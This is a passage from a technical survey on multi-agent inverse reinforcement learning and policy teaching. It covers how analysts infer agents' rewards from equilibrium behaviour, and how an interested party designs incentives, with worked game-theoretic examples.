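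$$P^{-i}_a(s' \mid s) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(\mathbf{a}^{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, \mathbf{a}^{-i}).$$

Agent $i$ therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and the group is at an equilibrium exactly when every agent's policy is optimal in its own process. Lin and colleagues note that Reddy and colleagues' original rewards depend only on the state. Let $P_\pi$ be the transition matrix when everyone follows their policy. The argument for one agent then gives

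$$(P_\pi - P^{-i}_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R^i \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ of agent } i.$$

Freihaut and Ramponi prove a version for any number of agents whose rewards may also depend on the joint action.

When agents act independently, the analyst compares each agent's policy only with that agent's own alternatives, rather than with every joint action a controller could have chosen. Ten agents with two local states and two actions each give 10,240 inequalities, compared with more than a million under a controller. The number of global states is the same, though, so the problem is still too large to solve for a flock of a hundred.

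Many rewards satisfy the inequalities, including one that is zero everywhere. According to Lin and colleagues' restatement, Reddy and colleagues choose among them by solving Ng and Russell's linear programme once for each agent. The programme maximises the margin by which the agent's action is better than its next best action, minus a penalty on large rewards.

Solving for each agent's reward separately can give different answers even when the agents share a reward. In the example with two copies of the two-state agent that both always go to 1, agent 1's only inequality is $R^1(1,1) \ge R^1(0,1)$. With a cap of $R_{\max}$ and a small penalty, its programme returns $R_{\max}$ in (1,1), $-R_{\max}$ in (0,1) and zero in the other two states. Agent 2's programme returns $R_{\max}$ in (1,1), $-R_{\max}$ in (1,0) and zero elsewhere. An analyst who believes the agents share a reward must look for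 a single function that satisfies both agents' inequalities. Maximising the sum of the two margins gives $R_{\max}$ in (1,1), $-R_{\max}$ in both (0,1) and (1,0), and zero in (0,0).

The programme also fails when agents randomise. An agent at an equilibrium randomises between two actions only if both are worth the same to it, so the margin is zero under every feasible reward. The penalty then pushes the reward to zero. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and at the equilibrium both choose heads half the time. Even with rewards that depend on the actions, the programme would give both players a reward of zero, which implies that neither cares about winning.

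### What the agents and the analyst must know

The analyst needs complete policies, including what each agent would do in states it rarely or never visits. A recording may not contain this information. The two agents above stay in (1,1) from their second step onwards, so a recording that starts there never shows what they would do in (0,0).

Agents are at an equilibrium when each responds as well as possible to what the others actually do. They don't need to know each other's rewards to do this, and might achieve it by long trial and error.

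The agents need to know the global state because the inequalities must hold in each state separately. If an agent cannot see part of the state, its true reward may violate some of these inequalities, and the analyst would misread the agent, as with the robot that drove past a charging station outside its sensor range. In a self-organising system, the analyst could make this mistake in almost any state.

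### A team that settles for the worse option

If we treat cooperation as a special case of equilibrium, a team at an equilibrium may be doing badly by its own standards. Suppose two colleagues exchange files, and each chooses between a new format, A, and an old one, B. Each earns 2 if both use A, 1 if both use B, and 0 if their formats differ. The analyst sees them both using B.

As with the two copies of the two-state agent, the true reward is consistent only with the equilibrium reading. That reading requires the common reward $r$ to satisfy $r(B,B) \ge r(A,B)$ and $r(B,B) \ge r(B,A)$. The central-controller reading also requires $r(B,B) \ge r(A,A)$, which fails because $r(B,B) = 1$ and $r(A,A) = 2$. An analyst who assumed a controller would conclude that the colleagues like the old format at least as much as the new one, when in fact they prefer the new one but neither gains by switching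 alone.

The true reward is consistent with the equilibrium reading, but that reading isn't enough to identify it. No inequality involves $r(A,A)$, so a programme with a penalty on large rewards sets $r(A,A)$ to zero and gives $r(B,B)$ the maximum. A computer trained on that reward would also choose the old format. The equilibrium reading can also discard useful evidence. If the colleagues had compared all the options together and still chosen B, that would be good evidence that they preferred B to A, but an analyst who assumed only an equilibrium would ignore it.

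### Five other solution concepts

Lin and colleagues work out the inverse problem for two agents under five solution concepts, each either stricter than a plain Nash equilibrium or different from it. The last three columns of the table below show whether each concept admits the agents' true rewards in three cases. Two cases come from the file-format game, and the third is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players defect. In that game, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0.

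| Assumed concept | Condition on the observed joint action | Both use old format | Both use new format | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | No agent gains by changing alone | Admits | Admits | Admits |
| Utilitarian cooperative strategy | The total reward is the highest possible | Rejects | Admits | Rejects |
| Adversarial equilibrium | Nash, and no agent loses if the other changes | Rejects | Rejects | Admits |
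| Coordination equilibrium | Nash, and each agent gets its highest possible reward | Rejects | Admits | Rejects |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | The total is the highest of any correlated equilibrium | Rejects | Admits | Admits |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | The total is the highest of any Nash equilibrium | Rejects | Admits | Admits |

In a Markov game, the same condition must hold in every state, with long-run values in place of immediate rewards. The cooperative strategy is the mediator's joint optimum with equal weights. Lin and colleagues illustrate it with a basketball team that tries to maximise its total points. For an adversarial equilibrium, they suggest two power suppliers that compete in a local market without either driving the other out.

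All five concepts rule out the true reward when the colleagues are stuck with the old format. Four of them assume that the agents have reached an outcome that is best in some sense. The fifth, the adversarial equilibrium, rules out the true reward because each colleague would lose if the other switched. An analyst who uses any of the five will infer the wrong reward for groups that have settled into a bad habit, which are often the ones someone wants to improve.

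An analyst who chooses the wrong concept can't discover the mistake from the demonstration alone. Zero reward satisfies all six conditions in the table whatever the players do, so no behaviour contradicts any of them unless the analyst already knows something about the rewards. Lin and colleagues therefore assume that the two players have agreed on a concept and that the analyst knows it.

For the cooperative, adversarial and coordination cases, a Bayesian method selects the reward. The analyst sets a normal prior over the rewards, and the method returns the rewards closest to the prior mean among those that satisfy the inequalities, with distance measured using the prior's covariance. If the prior mean is zero, the method returns zero rewards, so the analyst has to supply some information about the rewards beforehand.

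Assuming the wrong solution concept can lead to wrong rewards even when the prior is correct. Suppose the analyst of the file-format game uses the true rewards as the prior mean, is equally uncertain about every entry, and assumes a cooperative strategy. Both agents using B must then be worth at least as much in total as both using A. The nearest rewards that satisfy this constraint are 1.5 for either format, so the analyst, who started with a correct belief, wrongly concludes that the formats are equally good.

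For the two remaining concepts, Lin and colleagues know of no linear inequalities that pick out the equilibrium with the highest total, so they require only that the observed policies form an equilibrium. Among the rewards that meet this condition, their programme favours large ones that leave little to gain from cooperation. They measure this gain by letting the agents take the best joint action once and then return to their observed policies. In the file-format game, the programme again favours rewards under which the new format is no better than the old one.

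### Agents that are still learning about their teammates

An equilibrium implies that each agent already responds well to the others, but people who have just met on a rescue team don't yet know what their teammates will do. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) replace the teammates' known policies with beliefs that change during the task. They call their method MIRL-ToM, after "theory of mind", psychologists' term for reasoning about what others want and believe.

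The analyst first lists a few possible reward functions, or profiles, for the team members. At each moment, the method uses each member's behaviour so far to calculate how probable each profile is for that member. It then learns one agent's reward at a time with single-agent maximum entropy IRL, simulating the teammates according to these probabilities.

Suppose a teammate cares mainly about either searching rooms or evacuating victims, and both are equally likely at first. The teammate enters an unsearched room, which a searcher would do with probability 0.8 and an evacuator with probability 0.2. The probability that the teammate is a searcher rises to 0.8, then to about 0.94 after another such action. If the first agent also searches at the beginning, it may just be uncertain about the teammate. Continuing to search the same rooms after twenty such actions is better evidence that it values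 searching for its own sake. A method that assumes known policies throughout would treat the two choices alike.

Wu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated search-and-rescue task with two players in different roles. They report that it recovered the rewards of agents working with known and with unknown teammates, but that the choice of profiles was crucial. This is a serious limitation when the analyst knows little about the rewards in advance. If no profile on the list resembles what a teammate wants, the method can assign a very high probability to a wrong one, and the error affects the reward it infers for the other agent.

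The method relaxes the assumption about what agents know of each other's goals, but an agent can form beliefs about those goals only if it can track what its teammates are doing. An agent in a large swarm usually cannot track most of the others.

*MA-UITD* (2026) also uses each agent's beliefs about the others, and learns from recordings without further access to the environment. It looks for rewards that, given those beliefs, make the actions agents took more likely than the alternatives. This aim is more modest than recovering the true reward, and easier to defend because other rewards may meet the same condition.

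### How costly a wrong feasible reward can be

Freihaut and Ramponi's stag hunt showed that one observed equilibrium fits rewards that turn a coordination problem into a quite different game. To measure how much harm this can do, they use the Nash gap. An analyst learns a reward, trains new agents on it until they reach an equilibrium $\hat\pi$, and puts them into the original game with the true reward $R$. The gap is the most that any one of them could then gain by changing its policy alone:

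$$\mathcal{E}(\hat\pi, R) = \max_i \max_{\pi^i} \left[ V^i(\pi^i, \hat\pi^{-i}) - V^i(\hat\pi) \right].$$

This measure is zero if the new agents are at an equilibrium of the true game and positive otherwise. Freihaut and Ramponi prefer it to the single-agent approach of comparing values with the expert's, because different equilibria of the same game can have different values.

They construct a game in which the gap is large. Two agents each pick 1 or 2 in the first round. If both pick 1, agent 1 earns 3 and agent 2 earns 2. If both pick 2, the amounts are reversed. After a match, each agent earns 1 in every later round. If their picks differ, neither earns anything in any round. The analyst sees both pick 1.

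One feasible reward gives each agent 2 if both pick action 1. If they pick different actions, the agent that picked action 2 gets 2 and the other gets −1. After either outcome, both earn 1 per round. If both pick action 2, each gets −2 and then −1 per round. Picking different actions is now also an equilibrium, because the agent that picked action 2 would do no better by switching and the agent that picked action 1 would do worse.

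New agents trained on this reward may therefore fail to match, and they then earn nothing in any round of the true game. Suppose agent 1 picked 2 and agent 2 picked 1. Either could have gained 3 at once and 1 in every later round by switching alone. The discounted total of these gains is $3 + 9 = 12$ with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 102 with $\gamma = 0.99$. It grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the error matters most to agents with a long horizon.

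Freihaut and Ramponi state their result for any algorithm that returns a feasible reward that isn't constant, but their proof covers only one unlucky choice of reward, so it doesn't support such a broad claim. An algorithm could give each agent a reward of 1 for taking the action it was seen to take and 0 for any other. This reward is feasible and not constant, and the observed behaviour is its only equilibrium, so the gap is zero. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest that future algorithms should guarantee that the observed equilibrium is the only one. That guarantee is not enough, because this reward meets it but just copies the agents' policies, and so doesn't help predict what they will do when the environment changes.

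They also consider requiring every equilibrium of the true game to be an equilibrium under the learned reward. In the stag hunt, this would exclude both misleading rewards, because hunting hare together is not an equilibrium under either. But the analyst would have to know all the equilibria in advance, and a demonstration shows only one. Computing even a single equilibrium is intractable in general.

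### How many samples the analyst needs

Freihaut and Ramponi also ask how well an analyst can estimate the feasible reward set when the transition probabilities are unknown. They assume access to a simulator that the analyst can start in any state with any joint action, and they sample all combinations equally often. For a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, their bound on the number of samples is, up to logarithmic factors, of the order

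$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, |S| \prod_i |A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^4 \varepsilon^2},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A_i|$ is the number of agent $i$'s actions and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted Nash gap. The product is the difficulty, because every additional agent with two actions doubles it. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that learning an equilibrium from known rewards also takes exponentially many samples in the worst case.

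To check whether a particular reward fits an observed pure equilibrium, an analyst only needs to know what happens when at most one agent deviates. With ten agents and two actions each, that means 11 joint actions per state instead of 1,024. Freihaut and Ramponi need all joint actions because they want a guarantee for every equilibrium under the estimated rewards, including equilibria that nobody has observed.

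The guarantee applies to the whole set of rewards. With enough samples, every truly feasible reward has a counterpart in the estimated set that leads new agents to behave almost equally well, and the reverse also holds. But the analyst still has to pick one reward from the set, and more samples would not remove the misleading reward in the matching example, because it is in the true set.

### Does randomness make the equilibrium unique?

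Freihaut and Ramponi's main remedy is the bonus for randomness, which equals $\tau$ times the entropy of an agent's policy, where $\tau$ is called the temperature. The result is a quantal response equilibrium, in which better actions are more likely but every action has some chance. In a one-shot game where the other player chooses $b$ with probability $\nu(b)$, an agent chooses $a$ with probability

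$$\mu(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau} \sum_b \nu(b)\, R(a,b)\right).$$

Freihaut and Ramponi claim that this leaves a single equilibrium, without placing any condition on the temperature, and credit the idea to work by Leonardos and colleagues (2021) on competition between agents. Any positive temperature does give a unique equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but it may not in a coordination game.

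The game that pays two agents 1 for matching and 0 otherwise shows how high the temperature must be. If one chooses A with probability $p$, then A is worth $p$ to the other and B is worth $1-p$. Both must use the same $p$ at an equilibrium, because each agent's probability of A rises with the other's. It satisfies

$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{2p-1}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

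Choosing at random, $p = 0.5$, is always a solution. The right-hand side has slope $1/(2\tau)$ there. If $\tau$ is below 0.5, the slope is more than 1 and the equation has two more solutions. With $\tau = 0.25$, for example, there are equilibria at about 0.021, 0.5 and 0.979. The agents may nearly always choose A, nearly always choose B or choose at random.

If $\tau$ is 0.5 or more, random choice is the only equilibrium, and the agents match only half the time. So the equilibrium in this game is unique only when the agents don't coordinate at all. An analyst who sees two agents match almost every time knows that the temperature is low relative to the reward and that the game has other equilibria.

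This does less damage to the inference than one might expect. The formula for $\mu(a)$ describes one agent's best response to the other's actual behaviour, and that response is unique whether or not the equilibrium is. The analyst can turn it round:

$$\sum_b \nu(b)\, [R(a,b) - R(a',b)] = \tau \ln \frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(a')}.$$

With $p \approx 0.979$ and $\tau = 0.25$, this gives an average advantage of about 0.96 for A, which is correct. But the analyst can't predict from the reward and temperature alone, even if both are exactly right, whether newly trained agents will settle on A, settle on B or choose at random. If half of the agents come from one training run and half from another, the two halves may settle on different options and fail to match.

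Randomness in the agents' choices still helps the analyst recover the reward. In Freihaut and Ramponi's experiments with simple games, the rewards recovered from a quantal response equilibrium correlated much more closely with the true rewards than those recovered from a Nash equilibrium, and they created no new pure equilibria. The action probabilities in a quantal response equilibrium show how much better the best action is than the others, whereas a pure equilibrium only identifies it.

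The drawback is that the analyst must estimate small probabilities. The two-player version of the sample bound includes a factor of $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the lowest probability that either agent gives to any action. This factor is 16 when the agents choose at random and about 5 million at the equilibrium where they choose A 97.9 per cent of the time. As an upper bound, it may overstate the number of samples needed, but well-coordinated agents do make few informative mistakes.

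### What random behaviour can identify

From average rewards, the analyst learns how good each action is against the other agent's current behaviour, but not against each of the other agent's actions. With two players who have $|A|$ and $|B|$ actions, a full reward function has $|S||A||B|$ entries, while one agent's policy gives at most $|S||A|$ equations. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that without further assumptions only the average reward is identifiable, and that even this requires additional conditions.

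An example in an earlier version of Freihaut and Ramponi's paper shows what an extra assumption can do. Two hunters each earn 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 if they split. Their temperatures differ, and they choose stag with probabilities 0.78 and 0.89. The numbers fit temperatures of 2 and 1, although the paper lists the first as 0.5, which is its inverse. Suppose the analyst knows the temperatures and knows that the hunters have the same reward function. Let $x$ be the advantage of stag when the other hunter chooses stag, and $y$ the advantage of hare when the other chooses hare. Then

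$$0.89x - 0.11y = 2\ln\frac{0.78}{0.22} \approx 2.53, \qquad 0.78x - 0.22y = \ln\frac{0.89}{0.11} \approx 2.09.$$

The solution is $x \approx 2.97$ and $y \approx 1.03$, close to the true values of 3 and 1. This works because the hunters share a reward but behave differently, so each demonstrates a response to a different partner under the same reward. If they had the same temperature and policy, the two equations would be identical. This is a problem for the study of swarms because analysts often assume that all agents are interchangeable, in which case additional agents provide more data but no new equations.

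Freihaut and Ramponi also consider rewards that are the sum of one part for each player's action, $R(s,a,b) = R_A(s,a) + R_B(s,b)$. Under certain conditions, an analyst can then recover the reward up to a constant by observing two suitable environments, or the same agent against two different opponents. This assumption rules out rewards for coordination, because it requires the two matching outcomes to have the same total reward as the two mismatched ones, and in the matching game these totals are 2 and 0. The assumption suits agents that interfere with each other's movements but whose rewards don't depend on what the others do, such as robots that each have their own deliveries to make.

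Another way to restrict the reward is to describe it by a small number of features with unknown weights. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) does this for competitive games with an entropy bonus. The reward is unique if the agents' behaviour gives as many independent equations as there are weights. Otherwise, the method returns the set of all weights that satisfy the equations and stay within a fixed size. Reporting this set, rather than choosing one reward from it, shows how much remains unknown and lets an analyst check whether a proposed decision would be good under every possible reward in it.

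All these calculations use the temperature, which the analyst rarely knows. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves behaviour unchanged, so agents who care a lot but choose carelessly look the same as agents who care less but choose carefully. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) deals with this by fixing the overall size of the weights, which makes the absolute size of the reward a convention. The weights and the temperature are then both uniquely determined exactly when there are enough independent equations and the agents don't choose all their actions equally often.

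### Learning by changing one player's behaviour

When agents reveal their rewards only against the partners they happened to have, the analyst can try giving them different partners. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies this in games where a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The leader, who is also the analyst, knows its own reward and wants to learn the follower's so that it can choose a good policy.

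One of their applications is protecting wildlife from poachers. Suppose a ranger spends half the time in the north of a park and half in the south. One poacher earns 2 in the north if the ranger is away and 0 if the ranger is there. Another has a good hiding place and earns 1 in the north either way. Both expect to earn 1 there, so they behave identically if the south is worth the same to each of them. If the ranger moves to the north permanently, the first poacher expects to earn nothing there and has reason to leave, while the second still earns 1 and has no reason to. A short trial of a different patrol could therefore distinguish the two poachers, even though years of data from the original patrol would not.

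Bergerault and colleagues measure how much less reward the leader gets than it could have got by knowing the follower's true reward. This loss accounts for the follower's response to each policy, unlike the Nash gap, which compares policies while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. They prove that for some games, observing responses to only one leader policy is not enough, whichever policy it is. However many responses the leader observes, no algorithm can guarantee, with a probability above one half, that the loss falls below a certain positive level.

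Their method varies the leader's policy instead. It describes the follower's reward by $d$ weights on known features and estimates them by maximum likelihood from the responses so far. It then selects policies whose responses should be informative about the weights. After $K$ interactions, the leader's loss is at most of order $d/\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also show that no method can do better than order $\sqrt{d/K}$ in the hardest games, so the method's dependence on $K$ is the best possible, though its dependence on $d$ may not be.

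These guarantees hold for one leader and one follower in a repeated one-shot game. They also assume that the follower responds to each policy according to its own reward. A poacher who realised that the ranger was experimenting might behave differently during the trial to mislead him.

Most importantly, the analyst has to control one of the players. In a shoal of fish or a swarm of robots, this could mean steering one member and watching how its neighbours respond. An analyst who has only recordings can look for times when some agents changed their behaviour independently of the others, and compare how the others behaved before and after.

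## Incentives for agents whose rewards are already known

The ranger in the poaching example can learn about a poacher by changing his own patrols, because he is one of the players. Someone outside the game can change the environment instead. Suppose a website owner wants visitors to read a safety page before they order. The owner can't control where they click, but can put a discount code on the safety page. Policy teaching means choosing incentives like this so that agents who pursue their own rewards follow the policy that an outsider, called the interested party, wants.

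Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, solve the problem for one agent, and Dufton and Larson (2009), in *Multiagent Policy Teaching*, extend the solution to many agents in the same environment. Both papers use the Ng and Russell condition, but for a different purpose from IRL. In *Multiagent Policy Teaching*, an interested party starts with a policy the agents may not follow yet, knows every agent's reward, and looks for the cheapest addition to those rewards that makes the policy optimal. The condition limits how the rewards may change, and nobody learns a reward from demonstrations.

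### The linear programme

An incentive $\Delta(s)$ is a number, zero or more, that an agent receives on top of its own reward whenever it is in state $s$. The agent then plans as if its reward were $R + \Delta$. If it follows the target policy $\pi_T$ from state $s$, the expected discounted total of the incentives it collects is

$$V_\Delta(s) = \Delta(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi_T(s))\, V_\Delta(s').$$

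The cost of the incentive is this total from the start state, and it must not exceed a budget $D_{\max}$.

Dufton and Larson's agents all face the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but agent $i$ has its own reward $R^i$. The incentive is a change to the common environment, so every agent receives the same $\Delta$. For each action $a$ that the target policy passes over, let

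$$C_a = (P_{\pi_T} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\pi_T})^{-1}.$$

The Ng and Russell condition for the changed reward is then $C_a(R^i + \Delta) \ge \varepsilon$. The small positive number $\varepsilon$ makes the target policy strictly better than the alternatives, because an agent that was indifferent might do something else. The interested party knows $R^i$, so $C_a R^i$ is just a list of numbers and can move to the other side:

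$$C_a \Delta \ge \varepsilon - C_a R^i \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

These inequalities now bound the incentive. For any given state and action, the left-hand side is the same for every agent and only the number on the right differs. If $\Delta$ satisfies the inequality with the largest number, it satisfies the others too, so the interested party can discard all but that one. The full programme is

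$$\min_\Delta\, V_\Delta(\text{start}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_a\Delta \ge \max_i\,(\varepsilon - C_a R^i), \quad 0 \le \Delta \le \Delta_{\max}, \quad V_\Delta(\text{start}) \le D_{\max}.$$

It has as many inequalities for a thousand agents as for one.

In the two-state world, let the target be "always go to 1", with $\gamma = 0.9$ and two agents that start in state 0. The first agent prefers state 0 by 1 and the second by 0.4. Every row of $C_a$ is $(-1, 1)$, so the first agent requires $\Delta(1) - \Delta(0) \ge 1 + \varepsilon$ and the second requires $\Delta(1) - \Delta(0) \ge 0.4 + \varepsilon$, which the first inequality already implies. An agent that follows the target spends its first step in state 0 and all later steps in state 1, so the cost is $\Delta(0) + 9\Delta(1)$. The minimum-cost incentive that teaches both agents is therefore 0 in state 0 and just above 1 in state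 1, at a cost of just above 9. Teaching only the second agent takes an incentive of just above 0.4 in state 1 and costs just above 3.6.

The agent that is hardest to persuade determines how large an incentive every agent is offered. A third agent that preferred state 0 by 3 would raise the required budget to 27, no matter how many others needed only 0.4. The budget includes only what one agent collects. If the incentive is money, the two original agents together collect just above 18, whereas separate offers would have cost about 12.6 in total.

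Ruling out punishments also adds to the cost. A fine of slightly more than 1 in state 0 would change both agents' behaviour just as effectively, and each agent would pay it only once, on its first step. Zhang and Parkes note that other limits on incentives are possible and that their methods don't depend on this limit.

### When one incentive cannot teach everyone

Sometimes no permitted incentive teaches the target policy to every agent. This happens only if the limits on the incentive are too tight or if no reward for being in particular states can make the target strictly optimal. Disagreement between the agents is never enough to cause it, because if some state reward makes the target strictly optimal, a large enough multiple of that reward outweighs the agents' own rewards and, with no limit on its size, would teach them all. Adding a constant to every state removes any negative values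 without affecting behaviour.

Zhang and Parkes give an example of a target behavior that no reward for states can produce. In a world with two states, suppose the target is to stay in whichever state the agent is in. The agent strictly prefers to stay in state 0 only if state 0 is worth more, and in state 1 only if state 1 is worth more, so it can't strictly prefer both. The interested party can solve this by paying the agent for the action of staying instead of for being in a particular state.

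If the budget is too small to teach every agent, the interested party can try to teach as many as possible. With a budget of 5 in the two-state example, it can teach the second agent but not the first. Dufton and Larson suggest testing every group of agents, from the largest down, until the programme has a solution. This is slow, because 20 agents form more than a million groups. In the two-state world, the interested party can instead rank the agents by how large an incentive they need. With more states, different agents may need incentives in different states, in which case no single ranking works.

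An interested party may also accept behaviour that is close to the target. Dufton and Larson propose several measures of closeness. One compares the transition probabilities of the two policies state by state. Another compares which states an agent visits along the way, though they found this harder to define. The measure they test compares where agents end up. Let $r_T$ list the long-run share of time that the target policy spends in each state, and let $r_i$ be the same list for agent $i$. The agent's score is

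$$e^{-\lVert r_T - r_i \rVert^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match. The interested party maximises either the sum of the scores or the lowest score.

An interested party that values the sum of the agents' scores may pay for incentives when one that values only the lowest score would not. In the two-state example, an agent that always goes to 0 has a score of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. With a budget of 5, teaching the second agent raises the sum from about 0.27 to 1.14. The lowest score stays at about 0.14, so an interested party that values only that score gains nothing by paying.

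Maximising similarity is much harder than solving the linear programme, because the agents' policies become unknowns. In an exact formulation, the number of variables and constraints grows with the number of agents and the square of the number of states. Dufton and Larson instead use simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes to a solution and becomes less likely over time to accept changes that make it worse.

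### The grid-world tests

Dufton and Larson tested both approaches on grids in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. The target policy was to take the shortest path to the centre. Each agent's reward was random, with one preferred state worth 1 and every other state worth between 0 and 0.001. The discount factor was 0.99.

With the linear programme, all agents learned the target policy in every run. Solving time grew roughly linearly with the number of agents because the computer has to go through every agent's rewards to find the most restrictive inequalities, although the programme itself stays the same size. A 10 per cent chance of moving in the wrong direction made no significant difference to the solving time.

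Dufton and Larson chose a budget large enough to teach every agent in each test. The complete success therefore confirms that the programme works as the theory predicts, but doesn't show how often a realistic budget would be enough.

The tests of simulated annealing have a similar weakness. The reported times, averaged over 100 runs, again grew linearly with the number of agents, but each search stopped once it was within 0.01 per cent of the best possible score. That score was known only because exact teaching was possible, which gave every agent a score of 1, and the linear programme could have solved these problems exactly. An interested party would want the similarity method when exact teaching is impossible, and would then not know the best score or when to stop the search.

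### Agents that do not interact

Dufton and Larson's linear programme assumes that the interested party knows every agent's reward, wants the same policy from all of them, and gives them all the same incentive. It also assumes that the agents don't interact, so each can plan as if it were alone. For example, visitors to a website have different goals, but one visitor's clicks don't change what the next visitor finds.

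A later summary of the field places this method under mechanism design, but Dufton and Larson say that policy teaching is only related to it at a high level, since mechanism design is more concerned with how agents interact. Zhang, Chen and Parkes draw another distinction in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*. In mechanism design, a centre asks agents for their private information and then makes the decision for the whole system, as an auctioneer does with bids. In environment design, their own approach, the interested party infers what an agent wants from its behaviour, and the agent still chooses its own actions.

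If agents interact, the interested party could replace the Ng and Russell condition with Reddy and colleagues' inequality for each agent. With known rewards, these inequalities are still linear in $\Delta$. But each agent's alternatives lead to different global states, so the inequalities for different agents are generally not parallel and the interested party can't discard most of them.

A more serious problem is that this programme only makes the target an equilibrium, and the agents may already be at another one. For example, the two colleagues both use the old file format, although each would earn 2 instead of 1 if both used the new one. Their manager wants them both to switch, but both using the new format is already an equilibrium, so the programme returns an incentive of zero and the colleagues keep using the old one.

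The manager could instead promise each colleague slightly more than 1 whenever their formats differ. The new format is then the better choice whatever the other colleague does. If the other uses the old format, choosing the new one earns slightly more than 1 instead of 1. If the other uses the new format, choosing it too earns 2 instead of slightly more than 1. Once both have switched, the manager pays nothing because their formats match. Zhang and colleagues cite Monderer and Tennenholtz (2003) for the general result, in one-shot games, that an interested party need not always pay the rewards it offers. But the agents must believe that it would pay, and Monderer and Tennenholtz put no limit on what it can promise.

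Dufton and Larson leave interacting agents for later work. They suggest using a Markov game in which the interested party is an extra player whose actions change the other players' future rewards. They describe this as conceptually simple but perhaps difficult to compute.

### Learning an unknown reward from responses to incentives

Zhang and Parkes don't expect an interested party to know an agent's reward in practice. Ordinary IRL can't recover it precisely enough, because an agent that always goes to state 0 might go elsewhere for an incentive of 0.01 or only for one of 100. Zhang and Parkes compare this to offering a car buyer a five-dollar discount, a mistake that anyone could make if they knew the buyer's preferences but not their strength.

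Their solution is active indirect elicitation, in which the interested party offers an incentive, observes how the agent responds, and uses the response to choose the next offer. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) develops the same approach. The interested party does learn about a reward from behaviour, but from one agent and with considerable control over the environment.

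The loop starts with all the rewards that are consistent with the agent's original policy. In each round, the interested party picks one of them, $\hat R$, as a guess. It then offers an incentive $\hat\Delta$ that would make the target policy strictly optimal if the guess were right. If the agent adopts the target policy, the process ends. Otherwise, the agent follows some other policy $\pi'$, which must be optimal for its true reward plus the incentive:

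$$(P_{\pi'} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\pi'})^{-1}(R + \hat\Delta) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Because the guess violates this condition, the interested party rules out all rewards that violate it and guesses again. If no remaining reward has an incentive within the budget, the interested party can't teach the target by the required margin.

Suppose the agent in the two-state world always goes to 0 and prefers state 0 by 1.3. The interested party knows only that both rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the preference is somewhere between 0 and 2. It guesses 1 and offers 1.01 in state 1. The agent still goes to 0, so its preference is at least 1.01. The interested party then guesses 1.5 and offers 1.51, and the agent switches. The interested party now has the behavior it wanted but knows only that the preference is between 1.01 and 1.51. It is also paying about 13.6, when just above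 11.7 would have been enough. Zhang and Parkes accept this overpayment because they drop the requirement of minimum cost when the reward is unknown.

The agent adds the incentive to its own reward, so its responses to these offers, such as refusing 1.01 but accepting 1.51, show how strong its preference is in the units of the incentive.

### How quickly the loop ends

Each failed offer rules out a small cube of rewards around the guess. If the guess were correct, the incentive would have made the target better for the agent by at least $\varepsilon$, so rewards very close to the guess would also have led the agent to the target. Only finitely many cubes of a fixed size fit among the possible rewards, so the loop must end however the interested party chooses its guesses.

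Guessing at the centre of the remaining set gives a much better bound. Any cut through the centroid of a convex set leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume, or about 37 per cent, on each side, so each failure removes at least that share. Zhang and Parkes prove that the number of rounds is then at most

$$|S| \log_b \frac{R_{\max}}{\delta}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{1 - 1/e} \approx 1.58, \qquad \delta = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma}.$$

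With two states, rewards of magnitude at most 1, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this allows at most 32 rounds. Counting cubes with the same settings gives a bound of about 3.2 million rounds.

Finding the exact centroid is too hard for large problems. Zhang and Parkes show that averaging enough random samples from the remaining set keeps the number of rounds logarithmic, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Since even sampling may be slow with many states, they also propose a shortcut that needs only a linear programme. It picks a guess far from the edges of the remaining set and an incentive that would make the target better by a wide margin, so that a failure is likely to rule out many rewards.

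In a simulated advertising network, an advertiser used the loop to persuade a publisher to arrange a website's links in a particular way. The loop took around 10 rounds on average with up to 100 states. With the settings above, the bound for the centroid method would be about 1,600 rounds for 100 states, so the shortcut seems to need far fewer rounds in practice than the theory allows. Zhang and Parkes report this result only in a footnote, without the details needed to judge how hard the problems were.

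### When the interested party has no fixed target

An interested party may care about results without having a particular policy in mind. For example, parents want their child home from school and would prefer the child not to stop at the park, but they don't know what a limited supply of treats can achieve. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) give the interested party its own reward function and look for the incentive that leads to the policy with the highest value under that function.

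This problem is NP-hard even when the interested party knows the agent's reward. It includes as a special case the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable combination of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. Here, each item is a behaviour the interested party wants, and its weight is the incentive that the behaviour requires. The linear programme avoids this difficulty because its target policy is fixed.

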